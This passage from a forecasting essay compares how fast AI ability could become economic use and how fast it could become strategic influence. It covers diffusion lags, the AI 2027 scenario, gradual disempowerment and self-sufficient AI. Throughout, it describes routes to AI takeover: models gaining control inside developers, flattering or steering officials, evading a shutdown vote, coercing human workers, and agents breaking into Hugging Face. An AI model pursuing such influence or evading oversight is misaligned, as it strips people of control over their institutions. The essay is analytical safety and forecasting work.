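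The insurer next has to find out whether it can trust the model. If the model gets 95 per cent of claims right, it makes 50 mistakes a day. If these mistakes all involve storm damage, people can handle the storm claims and leave the others to AI, but if the mistakes could be in any claim, people have to check all 1,000.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, calls this property consistency. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he describes his team's tests of consistency and three other kinds of reliability: whether an agent still works after small changes in its surroundings, whether it detects its own failures, and whether people can undo its mistakes. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

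The insurer tests the model for six months. Meanwhile, its lawyers negotiate with the model's supplier and the regulator over who pays when the model wrongly refuses a claim. The insurer then needs nine months to train the remaining staff and redesign its procedures, since a claim no longer passes from a junior handler to a senior one. It finishes 22 months after the model became good enough to do the work.

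Automating the work also requires enough computing power at an acceptable price. Astra costs $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) it reads and $50 per million it writes. If it reads 200,000 tokens and writes 10,000 for each claim, handling 1,000 claims a day costs $2,500, probably much less than 40 salaries. One insurer can easily buy that much computing power, but if every insurer, bank and law firm wanted the same amount in the same month, there might not be enough chips, and the price would rise.

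### The part that people still do

A job that is mostly automated still needs a person to do the rest. Suppose a handler takes ten hours to process a batch of claims. AI can do nine of those hours of work in 54 minutes, ten times faster, but the handler still needs an hour to speak to customers and approve payments. The batch now takes 1.9 hours, which is about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the whole job would be only ten times faster.

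Whether claims handlers lose their jobs depends on demand. If the number of claims stays the same, eight people can do the work of 40. If lower costs let the insurer sell five times as many policies, it still needs all 40. Narayanan gives the example of radiologists, whose number has grown while they have enthusiastically adopted AI. A decade ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that almost no radiologists would be left within five years.

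It is also hard to predict which work will remain for people. An Epoch AI researcher expects that if AI learned to write better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the scarce skill would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. People who treat a job as a single task are therefore likely to predict its replacement too early.

### Weak models or unfinished engineering

Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed in 2023 about what the slow arrival of AI products showed. In *AI Timelines*, Cotra said that the kind of products she had naively expected in 2021 had arrived in 2023. She had repeatedly overestimated how well impressive lab abilities would translate into economic value. She took this as a reason to expect that AI would need more time and engineering than Kokotajlo thought before it could greatly speed up AI research.

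Kokotajlo agreed that products had come slowly but blamed unfinished engineering. He bet that if models stopped improving immediately and people kept building applications with them, AI would still produce many times more economic value in 2030 than it did in 2023. Another participant doubted the increase would be a hundredfold and added that growing from $1 billion to $100 billion a year is easier than growing from $100 billion to $10 trillion.

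The forecast depends on which explanation is right. If the models were too weak, someone had to invent better ones, but if the engineering was unfinished, it might soon speed up. Kokotajlo expected AI to do much of that engineering by the time it could work as a remote engineer. Cotra expected a more gradual change, with the first AI engineers joining existing teams and the teams adapting their methods to make better use of them.

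They also disagreed about how much extra time to allow. Kokotajlo thought that people underestimate delays when they imagine a plan step by step, but not when they extend a measured trend. He could easily picture AI replacing nearly all remote workers by 2025, so he doubled the wait, chose 2027, and saw no reason to add another 15 years. He admitted that he had been wrong to expect at least one AI company to take the fastest route, and that engineering and conviction might limit the companies more than computing power does.

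Some later evidence supports Kokotajlo's explanation. Using its standard software, the ARC Prize Foundation measured Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, at 62.7 per cent. The same model scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model remembers.

Anthropic let Claude run a small shop, setting prices and ordering stock for an office vending machine. Employees tricked it into stocking tungsten cubes and talked it into giving things away, and the shop lost money for months. Anthropic then added a second AI character as chief executive, which helped the shop make a profit, although excessive refunds still got through. Better organisation made up for some, but not all, of the model's poor judgment.

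Cotra has since found that she underestimated AI in software. In January 2026, her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, she guessed that the year-end time horizon would be over 100 hours on the same kinds of task, if anyone could measure it.

Progress outside software has been less even. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scores ten of its author's other predictions as of 13 August. Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. It was well ahead in mathematics, where agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but only roughly on track in logistics. It was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests, which the article attributes to poor reliability and judgment.

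She could not decide whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. It might be able to, but only with more preparation and expense than anyone wants for such a party. The party is an example of unfinished engineering that may never be worth finishing, and many small tasks in professional work are probably similar. For wedding planning, the obstacle seems more likely to be a weak model, because a large market already exists for anyone who could automate it.

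### How much firms use AI

US firms are adopting AI gradually. Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show that the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years, though many would still use it for only a small part of their work.

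Large firms have moved faster, with little effect on profits so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads. Narayanan's explanation is that AI mainly speeds up writing code, which he estimates was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. He says the rest is deciding what to build and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for.

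The two accounts fit together surprisingly well. If coding had taken about 36 per cent of the time, making it 2.8 times faster and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 per cent. The match is partly luck, because the 2.8 figure comes from the largest effect the researchers found, a 180 per cent increase in activity, and activity is not the same as speed. Even so, it is reasonable evidence that the rest of the job, not only the quality of AI's code, limits what firms gain.

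Employment figures are harder to interpret. The Argument cites research in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to the least exposed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) later put the gap at 19 per cent. But other research found that job growth across all ages was about one percentage point faster in highly exposed industries. Firms may be giving junior work to AI while hiring experienced people to direct the AI and check its output.

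### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan divides the process into four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with them, and whole industries reorganise. He thinks the last stage is the slowest and has not really started, even in software.

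Narayanan's main precedent is the electric factory. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left everything else in place, which brought little benefit. They needed about 40 years to learn that electricity could power each machine separately, which let them arrange the building around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and managed workers. Narayanan expects the "drop-in" AI worker to disappoint in the same way.

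He accepts that much of AI's economic potential already exists. He therefore partly sides with Kokotajlo over Cotra in seeing unfinished engineering as the obstacle, although he also thinks today's agents are unreliable. He expects the remaining work to take decades because so much of it happens outside the laboratory. Professionals have to pass on unwritten knowledge, and governments have to amend rules that often exist for good reasons.

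Kokotajlo replies that AI can do its own integration, which seriously challenges the precedent of electricity. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, but an AI that can do engineering work can write the software that connects it to a firm's database, and an agent that uses a screen and keyboard may not need special connections at all. Davidson has suggested that AI might also become able to do a whole job before firms have finished rearranging it.

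This reply is only partly right about the insurer's 22-month process. Suppose AI cuts the work on connections from three months to a week and the testing from six months to two. The faster testing saves no time overall, because the liability negotiations that run alongside it still take six months. If AI also helps cut the redesign from nine months to six, the whole process still takes about 16 months, because customers, lawyers and the regulator work no faster.

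A new insurer could avoid more of the delay because it would have no old procedures to replace and its customers could agree to the use of their data when they signed up. It might be ready in little over six months, once it had settled liability. It would then have to win business from established firms, which could also take years, but the competition would give those firms a much stronger reason to hurry.

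So AI can probably shorten the decades Narayanan expects by a lot in lightly regulated work, where a new firm can sell to anyone, but by much less in medicine or law. The reply also depends on AI being reliable enough to do the integration unsupervised. An agent that invents footnotes may also invent records when it moves a hospital's files, so people would have to check the integration as carefully as the work itself.

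AI developers face fewer of these obstacles than their customers do. They own much of the data their engineers need, write their own tools, and can tolerate a failed experiment more easily than a hospital can tolerate a wrong prescription. Kokotajlo therefore expected them to use AI systems as engineers much sooner than the rest of the economy would.

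## Estimating how fast ability becomes influence

An AI system that is good at strategy has no influence until it has access to something that matters and people act on what it does. Suppose AI becomes able to do most expert work in 2030 and able to take over in 2031. If firms need five years to put it to work but a capable system needs six months to gain power, AI gains power in mid-2031 but doesn't do most expert work until 2035.

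An AI system could gain influence inside the company that built it, by advising officials and executives, by making decisions that organisations hand over as they automate, or by controlling money, machines and other resources. How long each route takes depends largely on how many people have to cooperate. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes examples of all four. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its series of models from Agent-0 to Agent-5.

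### Influence inside the developer

A developer can give a model influence by deploying it internally, which doesn't require the agreement of any customer, regulator or purchasing office. The model needs access to the company's code, computing power and internal messages, and a coding agent gets much of that access anyway. Only the researchers who give it work and the managers who listen to it have to cooperate, perhaps a few hundred people in all.

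In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 takes over OpenBrain's coding in March 2027. From June, it also suggests how to divide the company's resources and how to deal with the government. Managers are sceptical at first but come to trust its advice as it builds a good record on short-term decisions. It is less useful when the effects of a decision are hard to judge, because it tends to tell people what they want to hear. By September, Agent-4 has significant control over daily operations, including cybersecurity. OpenBrain gives it the cybersecurity role because it is a superhuman hacker and the company fears Chinese spies.

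Six months is a short time for an AI system to go from excellent programmer to something like head of operations, but the early steps are easy to believe. A laboratory that runs thousands of experiments a day has to let software choose most of them, but its executives can still decide whether to merge with a rival or delay a product. A reasonable estimate is that an AI system following this route would gain influence over routine research in a few weeks and over the company's main decisions in about a year.

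### Advice to officials and executives

An adviser needs regular contact with people in power and enough confidential information to be useful. A chief executive can buy a subscription to a model and follow its advice the next day. A defence minister also needs security staff to approve the system and purchasing officials to sign a contract for it.

*AI 2027* allows for some of this delay. The US Department of Defense starts buying more from OpenBrain in late 2026, but its bureaucracy slows down connecting the systems. About a year later, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and separate copies handle secret material. Nearly everyone who has access uses it for hours every day.

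Agent-5 gains influence through ordinary lobbying and office politics, by giving excellent advice, and by playing down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. The AI Futures Project claims that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This route to influence therefore depends less on the persuasion effects described earlier, most of which faded within a year.

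Trust may take longer to build than the scenario allows. Suppose a minister's human advisers are right about 70 per cent of the time and the AI about 80 per cent. To be reasonably sure the AI is better, the minister needs to see the results of about 120 of its recommendations. That takes 12 working days if the AI answers ten small questions a day, but more than two years, plus the wait for results, if it advises on one major decision a week.

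Officials might trust the AI long before they have such evidence. In *AI 2027*, the committee that oversees OpenBrain relaxes partly because nothing bad has happened since it last decided to continue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes politicians who still make the decisions in name but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A company could reach that stage within months of getting a capable model. A government seems more likely to take one to three years, or less if it believes a rival state is ahead.

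### Decisions handed over as organisations automate

Organisations could hand their decisions to AI even if no AI sought power. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, and argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. About 60 per cent of US output pays for labour, and about 70 per cent is consumer spending, most of which comes from wages. States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI does all this work, workers lose their bargaining power. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to listen to voters, as in some states funded by oil.

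Competition drives the process. A company whose managers approve every purchase may lose business to one whose AI buys and invests by itself. People stop training for a profession they expect AI to take over, so fewer can do the job if the AI turns out badly. Attempts to protect people in one area can weaken them in another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, citizens come to depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depends on them.

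The AI needs authority to spend money, hire staff and choose suppliers, and many thousands of organisations have to grant it. Most of them have to automate first. This kind of influence is therefore a result of automation, although the two overlap in time. A bank might let AI set the terms of its loans while still employing loan officers to talk to customers. But the loss of bargaining power that worries Kulveit and colleagues requires AI to do a large share of the work in practice. If industries need decades to reorganise, as Narayanan expects, gradual disempowerment will take decades too.

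*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the same path as a flowchart. Capable AI becomes widely used and displaces people from their jobs until they can no longer afford what they need to survive. On this path, mass unemployment would come well before the catastrophe and serve as a warning.

People would probably react to such a warning. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have responded to earlier technologies. He also points out that people act on what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. Workers who expect AI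 to replace them might similarly strike, or vote for a ban, while it still does very little of their work.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think companies would use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion, and that competitors would displace anyone who refused to automate. This answer is fairly convincing for a single firm in a competitive market, but weaker for doctors or judges, whose professions control who may do the work. Jedlička's objection is therefore a good reason to expect long delays and reversals in some countries and professions, but it does not show that opposition would win everywhere.

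Expectations could also help AI systems gain influence faster. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people cause because they expect very advanced AI, whether or not it has arrived. A government that expects its rival to have such AI next year might put its own system in charge of military planning before testing it properly.

### Control of resources

Money is probably the easiest resource for an AI system to control. The system needs access to an account, a bank that will process its payments, and usually a person or company to act as the legal owner. A trading firm can arrange this in weeks. Computing power takes longer, since the owners of a data centre have to give the system authority over what runs there. Factories and weapons take longest, because someone has to build them, maintain them and connect them to the AI.

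In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described how AI might gain control of physical industry. AI companies would buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert the factories to make robots. At first the companies would pay millions of people to do the building. The workers would not need to know about construction, since an AI could watch through their phones and tell them where each part goes.

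He bases his estimate of the speed on wartime production. During the Second World War, American factories that had made cars helped raise aircraft production by orders of magnitude. He also guesses that Ukraine made a few hundred drones a year when its war began, and says it now makes several million. He thinks superintelligent managers could convert industry this way about five times as fast as people. He reasons that Elon Musk may build up factories about twice as fast as other leading industrialists, so people do not seem to be near the limit, and a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

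In *AI 2027*, the conversion takes about a year and produces a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If the factor of five is right, people alone would need about five years. When the interviewer asked whether regulation, lobbying and slow adoption would add to the time needed, Kokotajlo replied that the wartime examples already include such obstacles. That is a good answer if governments treat the project as a war effort, but in peacetime they would have less reason to waive planning rules or take over other firms' materials. The factor of five is also little more than a guess, since it relies on the record of one businessman with a great deal of capital and many able employees.

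### Why the delay might be short

Christiano has pointed out that fewer people have to put AI to use for it to take over the world than for it to speed up the economy. Suppose, for example, that each organisation has a 10 per cent chance every year of giving AI real authority. It would then take about six and a half years for half of all firms to do so. But if there are 20 important governments and AI developers, the chance that at least one does so in the first year is 88 per cent.

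The calculation supports a short delay only for lower levels of influence, because authority in one of those 20 organisations is not control of the world. An AI that wanted more influence would have to keep its position while gaining others. Christiano did not think the advantage made an early takeover likely. He expected most of the chance of an early takeover to come from cases where AI improves quickly and the economy is slow to use it.

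Kokotajlo thinks the economy is slow because companies have to design and test new products and robots, build factories and chip plants, and compete with established firms that have already paid for their equipment. A misaligned AI that only has to neutralise its opposition doesn't need to do any of this. Other misaligned AIs might get in its way, but Kokotajlo thinks they would share its interest in sidelining safety researchers. He notes that European empires conquered much of the world while they were fighting each other.

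The argument was stronger in 2020, when the opposition he had in mind was a handful of bloggers. An AI would now also have to get past safety staff at the large developers, outside evaluators such as METR, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The opposition can also include the developer's own management, since OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Convincing all of these people might still be quicker than rebuilding an economy.

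Secrecy could widen the difference. Kokotajlo imagines a cold war in which the great powers keep their best AI research to themselves, so that AI shapes military and political decisions while ordinary firms cannot buy it. Christiano found this hard to imagine, because a country that hoarded its AI would need a very large lead to stay ahead of one that used AI throughout its economy and so grew faster. His objection applies mainly to hoarding that lasts for years. A developer would give up much less by keeping its AI secret for a few months, and that might be long enough for a model to become influential inside the company.

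### The precedent of European conquest

Kokotajlo uses European colonial expansion as a precedent for conquest before industrial growth, and it gives some idea of how far economic growth can lag behind influence. He thinks the point of no return had passed by 1700, 60 years before the usual date for the start of the Industrial Revolution and about 150 years before growth picked up. In the year 1000, nobody could have said whether any one region's people and values would come to dominate the world. By 1700 it was fairly clear that Europe's would, and other peoples could do little to prevent it.

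Some conquests were very fast. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than many good products need to win a market. Kokotajlo concludes that a modest advantage can be enough if the conqueror starts small and builds on each success. He accepts that many wars take much longer, and suspects that politics is faster than war and even less predictable.

Christiano described a slow takeoff as being like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. Throughout that period, AI systems would already have gained power but the economy would still look normal.

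Kokotajlo accepts that other historical cases might fit as well or better, and he is unsure what would correspond to a failure of alignment. He also suggests that the conquest might already be under way, since the internet has connected the world much as sailing ships did, and large technology companies dominate it. AI might then correspond to the steam engine and belong to the period of rapid growth that followed the conquests.

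There are other reasons for doubt. Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of the people he fought, so his success is weaker evidence for the value of a small technological advantage than it first seems. European expansion as a whole took about two centuries. The conquerors also had home countries that their enemies could not reach, whereas an AI starts out on computers owned by people who can switch it off.

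The technologies also differ. Ships and guns were useful for conquest but not for manufacturing, so industrial growth required separate inventions. By contrast, the same AI model might be able to plan a military campaign and run a factory. The precedent shows that power can shift long before growth speeds up, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens or how long it would take with AI.

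### Why the delay might be long

People can withdraw an AI system's access, especially early on. In *AI 2027*, the oversight committee learns in October 2027 that Agent-4 may be working against the company, and votes six to four to keep using it. If two members had changed their votes, Agent-4 would have lost its influence, at least for a time. Senior officials are already consulting Agent-5 by December, but it still avoids an open coup because people could probably switch it off.

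An AI system becomes harder to withdraw as people grow to depend on it. In the scenario, most senior officials come to trust Agent-5 within a few months of December 2027, and losing it would feel like losing both their laptop and their best friend. A ministry that has consulted an AI for a month can return to its old methods the next day, but if it has let its analysts go, it would need years to replace them. Lasting influence may therefore require the slow changes in staff and procedures that also delay ordinary automation.

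Influence may also require wide deployment. An AI adviser in one ministry has little influence over a government whose other departments use different models, since officials can compare the answers. Christiano thought that in many of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the point of no return could come before growth sped up if AI was widely used before it added much economic value. That is possible with cheap assistants, which an organisation can give to everyone long before it reorganises their work. But firms and ministries usually wait until an important system has proved useful before they deploy it everywhere.

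The AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. If technicians stop maintaining a data centre's power supply, the models running there eventually stop too. This gives the technicians some power over the AI, even if they do not understand its plans and could not win an argument with it.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone for measuring this dependence: a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, with their chips, power stations, factories and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers and build places to house the chips. They would also have to repair all this equipment and find new sources of power and materials as old ones ran out.

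The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. AI might be able to run power stations while people still ran them, and it could then struggle to build the robots it needed before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because AI companies are already automating their own work and could buy or replace slower suppliers.

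In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee points to how slowly working machines have spread in the past. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots that seemed ready to appear everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a great deal since, but most pavements still have none. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a fully capable humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots. Robot hands are still much worse than human ones, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth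 buying, no matter how good its software is.

Cotra replies that software limits robots more than hardware does. If she is right, a better model could make existing robots much more useful, including the thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids that manufacturers already produce. She also thinks very intelligent systems might skip ordinary robots and direct research into tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

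Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to work out the rest by trial and error. Her answer is persuasive for chip factories, where demand is enormous, but less so for the many mines and small suppliers that the factories depend on, where automating the last few tasks may bring little profit.

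Even if Lee is right about robots, a takeover could come much earlier if, as Cotra thinks, AI could hold control while still needing human labour. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace people, by having them wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. But he thinks, or at least hopes, that people would not put up with it.

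An AI could gain control while still depending on human labour, as rulers always have, but the workers would have some bargaining power, depending on how many of them it needed. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, far too many for an AI to coerce in secret. If the figure is 30 million and robots take over 99 per cent of the work, 300,000 people are still needed. Cotra and Lee disagree about how far this number will fall. Lee expects the last 1 per cent of many jobs to stay with people in thousands of scattered places, such as a mine in Chile. Cotra thinks that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a few willing helpers or coerced workers could make a takeover much easier.

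Self-sufficiency is therefore a late threshold. An AI that killed everyone before reaching it would be destroyed along with them, but an AI would not need to reach it to control a government.

### The sequence in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings. In the one where OpenBrain keeps racing against China, AI gains influence, automates work and stops needing people in this order:

| Date | Event | What AI has gained |
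|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Agent-3 begins to advise OpenBrain on strategy | Some influence inside the developer |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, and firms almost stop hiring new programmers | Widespread use in remote work |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 controls much of OpenBrain's daily operation | Strong influence inside the developer |
| October 2027 | A newspaper reveals that Agent-4 could automate most white-collar jobs | The ability to do most expert work |
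| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior officials, in the last month when people could plausibly keep control | Influence over the government |
| 2028 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5, people lose their jobs, and factories mass-produce robots | Automation of work in practice |
| 2029 | People realise that they are obsolete | Near-independence from human labour |
| 2030 | A successor built jointly by the American and Chinese AIs kills almost everyone | Complete takeover |

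In the AI 2027 scenario, AI gains influence inside OpenBrain before the public learns that it could do most expert work, and gains influence over the government two months after the public learns this. The point of no return comes before most people have lost their jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the AI waits a long time to kill people because it must first automate enough of the economy to survive without them.

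The order follows largely from OpenBrain's choices. It keeps its best models to itself and trains them mainly for AI research, so outsiders have little chance to use them. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects real companies to do the same. He thinks they will automate AI research before law, and that most people will still be doing their jobs in much the same way when the first superintelligent systems appear.

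An earlier release would probably not have reversed the order. If OpenBrain had sold Agent-4 to everyone in September 2027, the insurer in the earlier example, which needed 22 months to automate its claims, would have finished in mid-2029. Slower officials would have made more difference. If they had needed two more years to trust Agent-5, it would have gained influence over the government at the end of 2029, after the job losses of 2028.

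The pace of AI progress matters too. The AI Futures Project thinks the improvements it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. If they happened five times slower, the five months between the release of Agent-3-mini and the loss of control would become 25. The insurer could then finish automating its claims with the weaker model about three months before people lost control.

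## Allowing for the automation of AI research

AI research is a small part of expert work, but automating it could bring forward every other ability in the comparison. Replacing every tax accountant with AI would have little effect on how fast AI improves. But if AI replaced the researchers at a leading AI developer, new systems might become much better at law, politics and military planning before firms and governments had put the previous ones to use.

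### How quickly a developer could hand over its research

In 2023, Kokotajlo estimated that about one day would pass between AI being able to do 99 per cent of AI research and AI actually doing it, unless somebody deliberately slowed the change. One reader called this wildly optimistic, arguing that no business can change that fast and that in most countries the law alone would impose a delay of about six months. Another replied that a developer would already have automated part of its research by then, so the 99 per cent mark would come at the end of a gradual shift.

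The reply is persuasive. A team whose agents already run most of its experiments only has to switch them to a newer model, and it can stop depending on its researchers long before it dismisses any of them. The team also avoids most of the seven months that the insurer in the earlier example spent on permissions and connections, because its agents already work inside its own code. The developer still has to find out whether it can trust the upgraded agents, which could take much longer than a day.

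In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan expects slow progress in most fields because he thinks AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside real organisations. An AI developer is one of those organisations, so its agents can learn AI research on the job there from the start, but they would have to learn hospital administration elsewhere.

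Cotra's estimate of at most a couple of years covers the whole AI industry, including chip factories and power stations, so it does not contradict Kokotajlo's estimate for computer work inside one company. But she expects more delay within the company than he does. In *AI Timelines*, she doubted that the first systems that seemed to do an OpenAI engineer's job would make research ten times as fast.

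A developer that automates its research as fast as possible has to give up some control, which gives AI influence over its decisions even if nobody intended that. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that having people do most of the management, approval and review limits how fast research can go. But if they stop checking the AI's work, they may give it the power to take over.

### Cotra's six milestones

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures automation by how much a sector's output would fall if people suddenly did none of the work. In farming it would fall by 100 per cent, because tractors and combine harvesters cannot run a farm by themselves. She defines three thresholds:

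- **Adequacy:** machines can make some progress without people, however slowly.
- **Parity:** losing the machines would slow the work more than losing all the people.
- **Supremacy:** the work would go faster without people.

AI has reached supremacy in chess. A person paired with a chess program can still draw against another program, but only by accepting every move their own program suggests.

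Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes the chips, factories and power stations that AI needs. She expects adequacy in AI research in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. For production, she told 80,000 Hours that superhuman AI might need a year or two to control enough machinery to make more of itself. The table gives these intervals as approximate years, counting from 2026.

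| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | By 2028, possibly already | 2032 or 2033 |
| Parity | 2030 | Later, as AI and robots spread |
| Supremacy | 2031 | Later still |

Production adequacy is close to what Cotra elsewhere calls self-sufficient AI. She thinks a takeover would be trivial once AI reached production supremacy.

It will be hard to notice when AI agents become adequate at research, meaning that they can advance the field without human help. Cotra thinks today's agents would get badly stuck within weeks if nobody helped them, but she would not be totally shocked to learn that they were already adequate. Tens of thousands of them might advance the field a little over several years, while writing a lot of terrible code. No company would test this, because its human researchers are so much better.

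Research parity matters more for strategic influence. Once a developer reaches it, switching off the AI would slow research more than losing every human researcher. Managers who suspected the AI of working against them would have to accept that slowdown to suspend it, and a rival might overtake them as a result. AI would therefore probably have strong influence inside the developer by the time the developer reached parity, even if most lawyers and accountants were still doing their own work.

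Cotra's definition of "full automation" of AI research goes somewhat beyond parity. It requires that the leading company's progress would slow by less than 25 per cent if it fired all its technical staff, a figure she calls arbitrary. She also warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecasts of people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

### The research feedback

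Automated research could speed itself up, because better AI can do more research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. AI's growth adds little to the combined total while its share is small, but adds a great deal once AI does as much as people. They expect this to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

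Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly research gets harder. A simple model uses software efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets from a fixed set of chips. In this model, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when developers double their total research effort to date.

To double efficiency, developers have to multiply their cumulative effort by 2<sup>1/r</sup>. If *r* is 1.2, that is a factor of 1.78, so each doubling needs 1.78 times as much new effort as the one before. If the research staff never grew, each doubling would also take 1.78 times as long as the one before, and progress would slow.

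If AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who do twice as much research in a month. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2, or 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>, times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
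|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 24 months | 38 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 30 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 59 months | 321 months |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table ends after ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient. With a modestly lower *r*, reaching that point takes almost 27 years instead of a little over three.

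Even with *r* below 1, automation could greatly speed up progress at first. Suppose the AI researchers do so much more work than the people they replace that the first doubling takes one month instead of six. With *r* at 0.7, five doublings would then take about ten months. That might be enough for AI to reach both thresholds before the slowdown mattered.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. *Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) gives an estimate of about 0.8 for a computer chess program. For modern AI, developers have increased their research staff and computing power at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from each. Forecasters should therefore take values both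 above and below 1 seriously.

### Limits on the feedback

The simple model's most important omission is computing power for experiments. However many ideas AI researchers have, they need chips to find out which ones work. If the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers might make research only 60 per cent faster. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling would then take 1.78 ÷ 1.6, or about 1.1 times as long as the last. Progress would therefore slow down, although it accelerated in the table with the same value of *r*.

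Kokotajlo accepted in 2023 that AI engineers would do little to speed up the supply of chips. But he guessed that a remote AI engineer that thought at ten times human speed could make OpenAI's progress in algorithms about ten times as fast. He credited algorithms with roughly half of all AI progress. If that half went ten times as fast and the other half did not change, AI as a whole would improve about 5.5 times as fast.

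The figures in MacAskill and Moorhouse give software a slightly larger share. Computing power for the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements made after the main training add perhaps another threefold, according to an informal estimate by Anthropic.

AI also has to choose its experiments well. Redwood Research reports that most research at AI companies either needs expensive tests or depends on good judgment about what to try and how to read the results. An AI that used expensive experiments more efficiently than the best human researchers could speed up progress enormously, but Redwood Research estimates that this is at least several years away at the current rate. In the meantime, AI could help through speed. Much current progress comes from fairly dull work, and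 an AI with mediocre judgment could do months of it by itself once a person supplied the idea.

Other omissions could make the feedback stronger. The model counts the number of AI researchers but ignores that later ones would be cleverer. It also leaves out chip-making, where Cotra points out further feedback loops, since AI could improve the design of chips, the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories. These improvements need outside suppliers and physical work, so they would probably come later than better software.

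### How faster research could reverse the order

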